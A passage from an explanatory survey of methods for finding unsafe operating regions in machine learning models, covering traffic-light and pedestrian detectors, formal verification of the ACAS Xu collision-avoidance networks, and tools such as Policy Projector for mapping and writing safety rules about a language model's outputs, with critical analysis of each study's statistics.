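VATLD also generates traffic lights that the detector might miss. It starts with a light that the detector found, makes 512 random variations of its 32 numbers, rebuilds a picture from each and pastes it back into the street scene. It uses the detector's scores on these scenes to find the direction in which confidence falls, then moves the numbers that way until the score drops below 0.5 or a number reaches its limit of two standard deviations. The changes are visible, for example as a darker light, unlike the noise that ordinary attacks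 on image models add.

The search succeeded for 6,830 of 7,286 lights (93.7%), but the detector would not necessarily miss that many on the road. The decoder's rebuilding of the lights may have caused some of the failures, since Gou and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed a light that had been rebuilt without any change.

### Bright red lights and dark ones

The map of the test data had green lights at one end and red lights at the other, and the detector did worse on red. One area of low confidence surprised the experts because its red lights looked clear and bright. When they selected it, dimensions 7 and 13 ranked highest. The bars showed that very bright red lights were much more common in the test data than in the training data, which would explain the low confidence. The experts found a similar problem with a cluster of yellow lights.

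The detector also had low confidence on lights in the middle of the map, although the training data contained many like them. These lights were dark or ambiguous in colour, and small changes could make the detector miss them. The experts opened the original scenes and saw that the lights were far away, partly hidden, or in the shadow of a building or tree. Unlike a value of dimension 7, these are conditions a test driver can look for.

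The meaning of dimension 7 also varied along its range. Its low end contained bright red lights, and its middle range contained lights of ambiguous colour. A narrower range near the middle, combined with dimension 28, picked out the yellow lights. The training had therefore only partly separated the visual properties, and "brightness" would have been the wrong label for much of dimension 7.

The program also revealed errors in the labels. When the experts selected confident detections that matched no label, they found real traffic lights that the annotators had missed. Less confident detections that matched no label included pedestrian signals and the rear lights of cars.

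### What retraining achieved

The experts used these findings to choose which lights to generate for retraining. The table gives average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of lights found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows results on altered lights from the search described above.

| Lights added for retraining | Overall | Green | Yellow | Red | Altered lights |
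|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 0.478 | 0.752 | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.368 |
| 940 bright red and yellow lights | 0.493 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.643 | not reported |
| 3,401 altered lights from the automatic search | 0.504 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| The same 3,401, plus 1,242 in ranges the experts chose | 0.518 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.599 | 0.564 |

The last row has the best overall score, but only the score for yellow lights improved. Red stayed the same and green got worse. Adding bright red and yellow lights produced a smaller overall gain but was the only strategy that helped with red. A tester who weighs errors by harm might prefer that strategy, since a car that misses a red light may drive into crossing traffic.

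The experts' choices account for the difference between the last two rows. On real images, it is 0.014, about as large as the standard deviation across the five training runs. On altered lights, the difference is clearer (0.036), but the guided version also had 37% more altered lights to learn from. A fair comparison would have given the other version 1,242 more lights from the automatic search.

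The experts found the bright red and yellow regions in the test data, and the team then measured the improvement on that same data, so it was not held out. The score for red covers all red lights, so it does not show how much the detector improved on the bright ones.

The testers said the visual summary was the most useful feature, and the company deployed the program on their testing platform. The testers found some displays "overwhelming", such as the maps showing the direction in which confidence falls, and asked for a way to export findings and track quality across models. But two of the four experts had contributed to the research, and the study did not compare the program with the testers' usual methods.

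### Grouping images by what influenced the model

VATLD's dimensions describe the pictures, whichever parts of them the detector uses. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, instead group images by the parts that influenced the model. A network of the usual kind computes a list of features F at each position (i, j) of a coarse grid laid over the image. A common method called Grad-CAM estimates how much each position contributed to the output, which gives weights W that add up to 1. The program then describes the image by

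F_W = Σ Wᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ

Two photographs of different birds on similar beaches will be close together if the model relied on the beach. The program divides the images into groups, increasing the number of groups until the members of each are similar enough. For each group, it synthesises a picture of the features the members share. The user can search a mosaic of these pictures for groups where the model relied on the wrong thing. When the user marks one, the program estimates which neighbouring groups have the same problem.

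In one case study, a model predicted whether celebrities had grey hair and was right 98% of the time. Machine learning experts found groups in which it relied on the mouth, the eyes or the background. The model was highly accurate on some of these groups, so a search for errors would have missed them. They could still become unsafe regions if the model was later used on people for whom the shortcut failed.

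The other case study used pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training data shown over water. The experts marked groups in which the model relied on the background, and Xuan and colleagues retrained the model with noise over the misleading areas. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. But the experts knew about this bias in advance, so the study does not show that they would have found an unknown one.

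Ten experts from outside the team used the program, and eight strongly agreed that it helps to validate models. The experts specialised in machine learning, not in hair or birds, the subjects of the two cases. Neither case involved driving, and the program works on models that classify whole images, whereas a traffic light detector also has to locate the lights. The method also depends on Grad-CAM, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge continuing doubts about how reliable such explanations are.

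### Labels from a foundation model

The Systematic Weakness Detector, described in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, takes its dimensions from a list based on the operational design domain. For pedestrians, the list includes age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, size and whether the image is blurry.

The program cuts out each pedestrian and discards the smallest crops, which are hard to label. It then uses CLIP, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses) that scores how well an image matches a text. For each dimension, CLIP chooses between descriptions such as "young" and "adult". The program combines these labels with a record of which pedestrians the tested model missed. It searches all single attributes and pairs of attributes for slices with high error rates, ranking them by

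score = 0.95 × (e_A − e) / e − 0.05 × (N − n) / n

where e_A is the error rate in the slice, e is the average, n is the number of examples in the slice and N is the total. The first term favours high error rates, and the second penalises small slices.

Wrong labels usually make a weakness look milder, because they mix the two groups. Let p be the share of "dark clothing" labels that are correct and q the share of "bright clothing" labels that are correct. If the tested model missed a fraction x of the people labelled "dark" and y of those labelled "bright", the estimated true miss rate for dark clothing is

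[q·x − (1 − p)·y] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose a model misses 30% of people in dark clothes and 10% of everyone else. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the observed rates are 26% and 12%. The formula gives (0.9 × 0.26 − 0.2 × 0.12) / 0.7 = 0.30, the true rate for people in dark clothes. People estimate p and q by checking 60 labels for each attribute, which is far less work than labelling the whole dataset.

The correction assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's mistakes, but the team's experiments indicate that this is not always true. A figure in deep shadow, for instance, may be hard for both. The team tested the correction on celebrity faces that people had already labelled, using a classifier that sometimes failed to recognise people in hats. The classifier missed 69% of women wearing hats. With CLIP's labels the rate appeared to be 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%.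 For people with hats and no beard, however, the correction raised the rate from 33% to 69%, well above the true rate of 51%. The team considers overestimates safer than underestimates, although overestimates can lead developers to work on the wrong problem.

The program then examined three models on images from roads and railways. For each model, the table shows the slice with the highest corrected error rate.

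| Dataset | Worst slice | Corrected error rate | Average error rate | Share of labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (roads) | Not blurry, occluded | 22.1% | 5.7% | "Not blurry": 48% |
| Cityscapes (roads) | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% | 1.5% | "Dark skin": 55% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | Young, dark skin | 100% | 64.4% | "Young": 42%; "dark skin": 56% |

The last column makes these results doubtful. All five of the top slices for BDD100k include "not blurry", but more than half the pedestrians with that label were blurry. The correction divides the observed gap between the two groups by p + q − 1, which here is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19. This makes the gap about five times larger, including any part of it that is due to chance. The divisor is also very uncertain, because p and q each have a standard error of 0.06. For the railway slice, the published difference from the average implies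 that the formula returned an impossible 110%, which the team apparently capped.

A higher miss rate for people with dark skin would be a serious finding. This method's advantage is that it states the suspicion in words a safety engineer can check. The next step would be to have people label the pedestrians in that slice and in a comparison group, without showing them which ones the model missed.

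A list drawn up in advance also leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee. The model's low confidence on bright red lights surprised the traffic light testers, who might never have put "too bright" on a list. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* acknowledges this limit and notes that other methods may find more novel weaknesses, if someone can work out what the members of each group they find have in common.

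### Setting the conditions in a simulator

Testers avoid labelling errors if they create the scenes themselves. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) described traffic scenes in a language called Scenic and rendered them with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one scenario, a car protrudes over a striped traffic island ahead of the camera. The description allows any time from 6:00 to 18:00, a range of angles and a distance of 5 to 20 metres. Scenic picks random values within these limits, so the tester knows the exact conditions in every picture.

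The team ran a car detector on 950 of these pictures and counted a picture as correct if

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) > 0.8

where TP is the number of cars found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of cars missed. With only one other car in the scene, a picture is correct only if the detector finds that car and reports nothing else. A program then looked for simple rules that separate the correct pictures from the rest, and the team tested the rules on another 950 pictures.

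The detector was right on 65.3% of the test pictures. It was right on 89.4% of those selected by one rule, which required the other car to be more than about 11 metres away. Accuracy is higher because the rule selects easier scenes. The rule's F1 score of 0.520 implies that it covers only about 27% of the pictures. On the remaining 73%, the detector was right about 56% of the time.

The rule for failures is more useful to someone looking for unsafe regions. It selected scenes with one model of car less than 8.84 metres away. Kim and colleagues generated 500 new pictures that fit this rule, and the share that the detector got wrong rose from 34.7% to 87.2%. A simulator makes this check easy, whereas someone working with real photographs would have to collect more. The result also seems alarming, since a car that close is among the most urgent to detect.

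Some rules are hard for a person to make sense of. In a scenario with four cars, the best rule for failures specified three car models and ranges for the amounts of red, green and blue in their paint. Restricting scenes to those that matched the rule raised the share of failures from 10.4% to 57.3%, but an engineer would struggle to explain why, or to recognise such scenes on a road.

The region may also exist only in the game, just as Smajić found a weakness on very close pedestrians only in synthetic images. In another scenario, the game added pedestrians nobody had requested, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues fixed the camera's position in each scenario and gave every allowed value the same probability. Their percentages therefore apply only to the generated scenes and do not measure how often a driver would meet such conditions.

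### Asking for a region in words

Newer programs let the user describe a suspected region without a prepared list. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups a detector's errors using embeddings of each object and its surroundings. One model then answers questions about each error image, and GPT-3.5 generates follow-up questions and a short explanation. The user can read a summary of each group, select an area on a map of the errors or type a query.

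Six machine learning practitioners who work on automated driving tried the program on everyday photographs rather than driving scenes. One noticed snow in some pictures and searched for "Car in the snow weather", then adjusted the search until it returned five false detections and eight missed cars. The program calculated that the detector had found 27% of the cars in this group, which corresponds to three of 11.

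Like ScrutinAI's 40 misses, this figure does not give a reliable rate, which would require all the successes too. The program writes explanations only for errors, so the search can return only errors. The program then adds correct detections whose embeddings are close to those of the errors, whether or not there is snow in the picture. If the detector had found fifty other snowy cars with different surroundings, the calculation would have left them out.

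The map helped one participant find a region of pictures of people with horses that the grouping algorithm had missed. Yan and colleagues then retrained the person detector on training images similar to eight regions that participants had saved. Its average precision rose from 0.754 to between 0.785 and 0.788, depending on how they chose the images. Extra training on the original data, a comparison missing from VATLD's evaluation, lowered it to 0.727, so the gain did not come simply from training for longer. But the team appears to have measured the gain on the same images in which participants had found the regions.

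The written explanations were sometimes wrong. According to one, the dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more likely detected only part of a dog that was lying among them. Two participants also found the explanations superficial.

*VibE* (2025) reports similar problems with generated summaries. Some, such as "people in various clothing", were too vague to suggest a hypothesis. A search for "makeup" in a set of faces returned mostly women. Five of the six participants still formed hypotheses from the summaries. The sixth found them helpful but preferred to look at the pictures.

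## Plots and proofs for an aircraft collision avoidance network

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has only seven inputs, whereas a photograph contains too many numbers for anyone to check a model on every possible picture. Because there are so few inputs, researchers have been able to study its neural networks both by looking at plots of their advice and by proving that certain kinds of bad advice never occur.

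The system advises one aircraft, called the ownship, how to avoid another, called the intruder. Its inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship need not turn. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

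The developers calculated scores for the five advisories in 120 million situations and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network that imitates the table and takes up only 2.4 megabytes. In about 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table and issued fewer alerts. However, its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of the situations, or about 2.5 million. The simulation averages do not show whether those differences are scattered harmlessly or concentrated in an unsafe region.

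### Reading a policy plot

Julian's team compared the network with the table by plotting the advice each gives. In these policy plots, the ownship is at the origin and every other point is a possible position of the intruder. Each point's colour shows the advisory the system would give if the intruder were there. The intruder's heading, both speeds, the time to loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory stay fixed, so each plot is a cross-section of the input space. Its axes are distances in thousands of feet, which makes it much easier to interpret than an embedding map.

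Someone who knows aviation expects certain patterns in such a plot. In a head-on encounter, the two sides should be roughly mirror images, with left and right turns swapped. An island of "clear of conflict" just ahead of the aircraft would be alarming, as would a patch of strong left turns inside an area of strong right turns. The plot should also show fewer alerts when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for longer.

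One of the team's own plots hid a fault. Besides the network, they tried a compression method that merges similar parts of the table. With vertical separation already lost, the plot for the most heavily merged version looked almost identical to the original. When they set the time to loss of separation to 60 seconds, the original table's advice changed but the merged version's did not, so the merged version issued unnecessary alerts. In the simulations it gave alerts in 63% of encounters, compared with 55% for the original table. The fault was obvious in the second plot, but only to a viewer who knew that the advice should have changed.

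The researchers, from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used these plots themselves. They do not report showing the plots to pilots or air traffic controllers, so the study is not evidence of what an aviation expert outside the team would notice.

### How a solver checks a whole region

An ordinary policy plot also has gaps, because a program calculates the advice at a finite set of points and something could go wrong between them. Simulations have the same limitation, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Formal verification covers every point. An expert describes a region A by giving bounds for each input, and a set S of unacceptable outputs. The property to prove is

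N(x) is not in S, for every input x in A,

where N is the network. A program called a solver then searches for an input in A that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it can rule out every input, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time.

A solver can rule out infinitely many inputs because these networks consist of simple parts. Each hidden node, called a ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a toy network with one such node, whose output is

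y = 3 − max(0, x − 2).

Suppose the property is that y stays above zero for all x from 0 to 4. When x is at most 2, the node outputs zero and y is 3. When x is between 2 and 4, y equals 5 − x, which is at least 1. These two short calculations prove the property for every x in the range. If the range extended to 6, x = 6 would be a counterexample, since the second case gives y = −1 there.

Each node has two cases, so 300 nodes could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them by adapting the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. The solver lets nodes temporarily have inconsistent values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into its two cases only after repeated repairs. Once it had split about 10% of the nodes, the bounds it had derived often determined which case applied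 to each of the others.

They applied it to a version of ACAS Xu that uses 45 small networks instead of one large one. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes this arrangement as a way to reduce running time. There is one network for each pairing of one of five previous advisories with one of nine times to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden nodes and takes the remaining five inputs.

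### A head-on intruder

Katz and colleagues' third property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The region A is:

| Input | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Angle to the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians (within 2.4° of directly opposite) |
| Ownship's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
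| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The unacceptable output is "clear of conflict". The team tested 42 networks, leaving out three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds of vertical separation remained. The solver proved the property for all 42 in 7.8 hours, averaging about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network.

This guarantee holds, but only for about one 40-millionth of a network's input space. The aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than three degrees. If the aircraft are at the same height, an alert is useful only if it comes much earlier, when this property does not apply. The property would also hold for a network that advised turning the wrong way.

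### Ten properties

The team tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. The times below exclude runs that the team stopped before the solver returned an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
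| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
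| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Of the 171 tests, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The completed tests took about ten days of computing.

Nearly all the counterexamples were for property 2, and the team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. As with the pedestrians at the edge of the image in the ScrutinAI study, much of the apparent failure came from the rule rather than the network. Someone who understands the system still has to decide whether a violation found by a solver matters.

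The reverse problem occurs when no rule covers an unsafe behavior. Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of them, because every turn changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a check of this whole loop that found the prototype unsafe. The earlier proofs remained valid, but they did not cover collisions.

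Plots don't require anyone to write a rule in advance, so they can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to forbid. But each plot covers only one cross-section, as with the engine models. A solver can check a whole region at once if someone has written down what to look for.

### From a counterexample to a plot

Property 8 shows how the two methods could work together. It concerns an intruder behind and to the right of the ownship, flying in nearly the same direction, with about 100 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The previous advisory was "weak left". The network should continue that turn or report that the conflict is over, but the solver found an input for which the network did neither. Katz and colleagues write that this confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table, which had already appeared in simulations, and that they would address it by retraining.

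A counterexample is a single point, so it does not show how large the problem is. An engineer could use it as the focal point of a policy plot, as in the engine tools, and draw the original table's plot beside that plot. A wide area of the wrong colour behind the aircraft would be a candidate for an unsafe region, while a thin sliver along the border between two advisories might matter much less. Changing the speeds and the intruder's heading would show how far the area extends. Once the engineer had described the area in words, the solver could check whether the property holds everywhere outside it.

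Some programs also produce plots without gaps. A network made of ReLUs divides any flat cross-section into polygons, and within each polygon its scores are linear functions of position. *SyReNN* (2021) presents a tool that calculates these polygons and draws the exact borders between advisories for an ACAS Xu network, so the plot is a proof that covers every point in the cross-section. The tool did this faster than an older method could produce a mediocre approximation.

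*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated a network's advice exactly along lines through the input space and found clear stretches where it advised strong turns amid advice for weak ones. An aviation expert would have to judge whether those stretches are dangerous. If they are, the method in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), which patches a network by correcting its decision boundaries directly, may be an alternative to retraining.

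### What verification tools can handle now

Solvers have become much faster, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Eleven took part in 2026, when three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The problems include property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and the best tools often needed only a few seconds. Developers built Vibecheck, one of the three tools that solved every problem, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

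Tools can also handle some very large networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But these properties concern small changes to particular photographs, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. An expert who suspects that a detector fails at night cannot define night scenes by bounds on pixel values, because no set of ranges contains all night scenes and nothing else.

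One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator turns them into a picture, and a second network uses the picture to estimate the distance. The solver can then check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance over a range of distances. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving eight and finding counterexamples to 12. Distance is a semantic dimension, so this kind of check is much closer to what a domain expert wants to know. However, the proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, which are at most 64 pixels square, and a real road may look different.

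Verification tools cannot yet handle models that resemble those in actual vehicles. The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used design, and takes images 52 pixels square. In the street scenes that Feifel and colleagues studied, a pedestrian 22 metres away is more than three times that height. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties for this detector. It also proved 123 of 200 for vision transformers, another common design, but these networks had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

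Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Nobody found a counterexample, so the organisers counted the answers as correct, although they had penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. Solvers can have bugs. They also usually calculate with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding meant Reluplex's results were not strictly guaranteed.

The underlying problem is also NP-hard, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case. Developers of tools for large networks therefore usually accept that the tools will sometimes give no answer, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains.

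Language models have too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts that are ten pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a checker that can only submit texts and read the outputs may have to try every one. It concludes that practical verification needs a region with a compact formal description, such as a set of grammatical rules. So far, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has certified the behaviour of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words, in individual early layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This is much weaker than a proof that a model never gives dangerous advice to a particular group of users.

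## Mapping the behaviour of a language model

An engineer can plot torque against speed because the engine model already has an input called speed. A language model's input is text, which has no ready-made axes. The length of a text is easy to measure but rarely explains a harmful answer. People therefore describe an operating region of a language model in one of two ways. They can define a concept in words, such as "messages that threaten the recipient", and have a person or a program decide which texts match it. The region then has a clear meaning, but its border is fuzzy. Or they can collect texts, turn each one into an embedding and treat a neighbourhood on the resulting map as the region. This makes the border easy to draw, but someone still has to work out what the texts inside it have in common.

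### Weak areas in current models

Even the best current models have weak areas that their average scores conceal. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. Every model answered every question six times. The score for a family is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions at once:

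family score = Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here cⱼ is the number of correct answers to question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and gets the fourth wrong once. It is right in 23 of 24 attempts (95.8%), but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a family score of 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms but 69.9% in vision.

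Some weak areas are as narrow as a single version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, the 18 models failed 78 of 108 attempts at one version but only 11 of 324 at the other three. People's sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to where such areas are, because the categories people found hardest tended to be the ones models did best on (a correlation of −0.64). Models almost always solved logical deduction problems, where people did worst, but did poorly at counting objects, which people found easy.

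Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Miscounting mugs is harmless, but the same weakness could be unsafe in an application that counts pills.

### From a cluster to a rule

In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025) describe Policy Projector, a program they built at Apple for exploring a language model's outputs and writing rules about them. It has three layers. A case is one input together with the model's output. A concept is a named group of cases with a written definition and optional examples. A policy rule states what should happen to cases that match certain concepts. The system can block the output, add a warning, or suppress or add a concept in the output.

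The program uses UMAP, a common method, to draw an embedding map of the outputs, and marks each concept at the median horizontal and vertical position of its cases.

The paper's walk-through follows Pam, a fictional policy designer working on a feature that summarises text. Pam notices a cluster far from the other cases, reads some of them and sees that they concern disputed territories. No existing rule applies to them, and the nearest concepts are "Weapons" and "Terrorism". Pam selects the cluster, names it "Disputed Territories" and asks the program for similar cases. It returns ten, but some are about historical conflicts, so Pam narrows the definition to ongoing ones. Pam also finds that the model often includes violent descriptions in these cases, and writes a rule:

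IF Disputed Territories, THEN ADD Neutral Stance AND SUPPRESS Violence

Pam then adds a warning that the summary concerns an ongoing conflict and may be biased.

One output from the team's tests shows the kind of problem such a rule addresses. The model summarised a message by stating that the Falkland Islands "are considered part of Argentina" because they are close to its coast. A reader could not tell from this summary that Britain disputes the claim. After the team adjusted the model, it summarised the message as information about the Falklands and Argentina's claim to them.

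The program can also suggest concepts missing from the existing list. Lam and colleagues tested this on a dataset with 18 known categories of harm by hiding eight of them at a time. A single run recovered 40% of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. The runs repeatedly missed adult content and conspiracy theories, possibly because the prompt asked for harms and these seem less obviously harmful than violence. A run that suggests nothing new is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

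### Where a concept ends

GPT-4o-mini decides which cases match a concept. It receives the concept's definition and one case, writes a one-sentence reason, and answers yes or no. The border of the region therefore depends on how GPT-4o-mini interprets the definition.

To measure the classifier's errors, the team took ten concepts that participants in the user study had written. The classifier matched an average of 12.5 of the study's 400 cases to each concept. One researcher labelled 30 cases per concept, including up to 15 of the matches. The classifier agreed with these labels 85.8% of the time. It found 99.2% of the cases that the researcher considered members of the concept (its recall), but only 67.2% of its matches were members (its precision).

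So about a third of the cases inside the measured region did not belong there. Suppose a model mishandles 50% of requests for medical advice and 5% of other requests. The error rate among the cases that the classifier labels "medical advice" would be

0.672 × 50% + 0.328 × 5% = 35%

and the region would look much safer than it is. CLIP's wrong labels had the same effect on the pedestrian slices.

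The measured recall could overstate the true recall, because for each concept the researcher checked most of the matches but only about 17 of the roughly 387 cases the classifier had rejected. If four of the rejected cases were really members, the sample would have a more than 80% chance of missing all four. If it did, the measured recall would be close to 100%, although the classifier had found only about eight of 12 members.

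People do not fully agree on the border either. A second researcher labelled the same 300 cases, and the two researchers' agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with them was 0.67 and 0.73. The border can also move if the company behind the classifier updates its model, even if nobody edits the definition. Lam and colleagues suggest using a language model to explore new concepts and then training a smaller classifier for those that become established.

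### What the map distorts

A flat map can show at most three texts as equally different from one another, by placing them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With four, the best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so two of the six pairs look less alike than the rest. The embeddings in Policy Projector have 384 dimensions, enough for 385 texts to be equally far apart, and any flat map of those texts would show differences that do not exist. UMAP is designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the distance between separate clusters means little, and a cluster may look denser or sparser than it is.

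Some participants in the user study relied on these properties of the map. One noticed that the marker for conspiracy theories was close to controversial topics but far from disinformation, and took this as a sign that the definitions were inconsistent. But if a concept's cases form two equally large clusters, its marker can land in the gap between them, beside unrelated cases. Another participant judged whether concepts were well defined by how tightly their cases clustered. This judgement may have been right, but the projection could also have produced the clustering. Lam's team advises users to redraw the map several times and look for patterns that persist.

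Existing labels also affect where cases appear on the map. By default, the program adds an embedding of each case's concepts and policies to the embedding of its output, which spreads out the crowded centre. Cases then appear close together partly because they share labels, which may hide new patterns that cut across those labels. Users can turn off the added embedding.

The basic map uses only the model's outputs, so some failures can't be seen on it. Suppose a message contains a threat and the model summarises it as "The sender wants to meet tonight." That summary will appear among harmless ones about meeting friends. Someone has to read the original message to find the problem.

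An empty area on the map may mean that the model never produces such text, that UMAP has pushed two clusters apart, or that nobody has tried the relevant inputs. If one in 500 real messages has a certain problem, a random sample of 400 has about a 45% chance (0.998⁴⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it. Red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, wrote the 400 messages in the study, so these were not a random sample.

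Similar inputs do not always get similar results, so an expert can misjudge how a model will handle an input even after testing many others near it. The four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam* would probably lie close together on a map of inputs, but only one of them produced mostly failures.

### Twelve safety experts at Apple

The user study involved 12 Apple employees who worked on generative AI safety, most of them as policy designers for a particular feature. Their task was to write a safety policy for a hypothetical feature that summarises an email or text message in one sentence. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, had produced the summaries. Participants first spent five minutes looking for gaps in a written list of harm categories. They then spent five minutes looking for more gaps on the map, wrote one rule, and used the program freely for another 20 minutes.

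Four of the 12 participants found no gaps in the written list. With the program, all 12 found potential gaps beyond those they had already mentioned. They wrote 31 concepts of their own, 28 of them distinct, and 24 rules.

Several of the problems are specific to summaries. One participant defined a concept for summaries that assume a person's gender without basis, though none of the 24 rules used it. Another wrote a rule to keep the model from repeating hurtful names. A third realised that a general rule against violent content could itself be unsafe, because it could stop people from learning that someone was threatening them. This participant wrote "Do not block threats", a rule that shows the summary with a warning.

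The version of the program in the study could join concepts only with AND, so the threat rule applied only to messages that matched all of violent content, graphic violence, interpersonal violence and a threat. A message such as "I know where you live" contains no graphic violence, so the rule would not have applied to it. The participant had wanted OR between the three kinds of violence, and the team later added OR and NOT. Three participants were at first confused about the difference between a concept and a policy. Others wanted rules that depended on whether the user was a child or lived in a particular country, which the data did not record.

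Eleven participants found the program helpful for writing policies, and all of them rated finding gaps as easier than in their normal work, though some still found it hard. But everyone used the written list before the program, so they may have found some of the extra gaps because they had spent more time on the task. The participants also worked for the company that built the program. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show whether the program leads to better policies.

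The team also tested whether the program could carry out the rules. To suppress a concept, the program trains a small adjustment to Llama's internal representations, which takes about 24 seconds. The team tried this on five concepts that participants had wanted to suppress, including name calling and graphic violence. For each concept, a researcher wrote up to five example summaries without it to train the adjustment. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether new summaries still contained the concept, and the share containing it fell from 72% to 31%.

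This test measured only whether the unwanted concept was present, not whether the summaries were still accurate or whether the adjustment damaged summaries of other messages. In one example, the adjusted model reduced a description of a woman with a chainsaw and a severed head to "a violent picture". That omits little that a reader needs, but if the model softened a threat in the same way, the recipient might not take it seriously.

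### Reading the transcripts of agents

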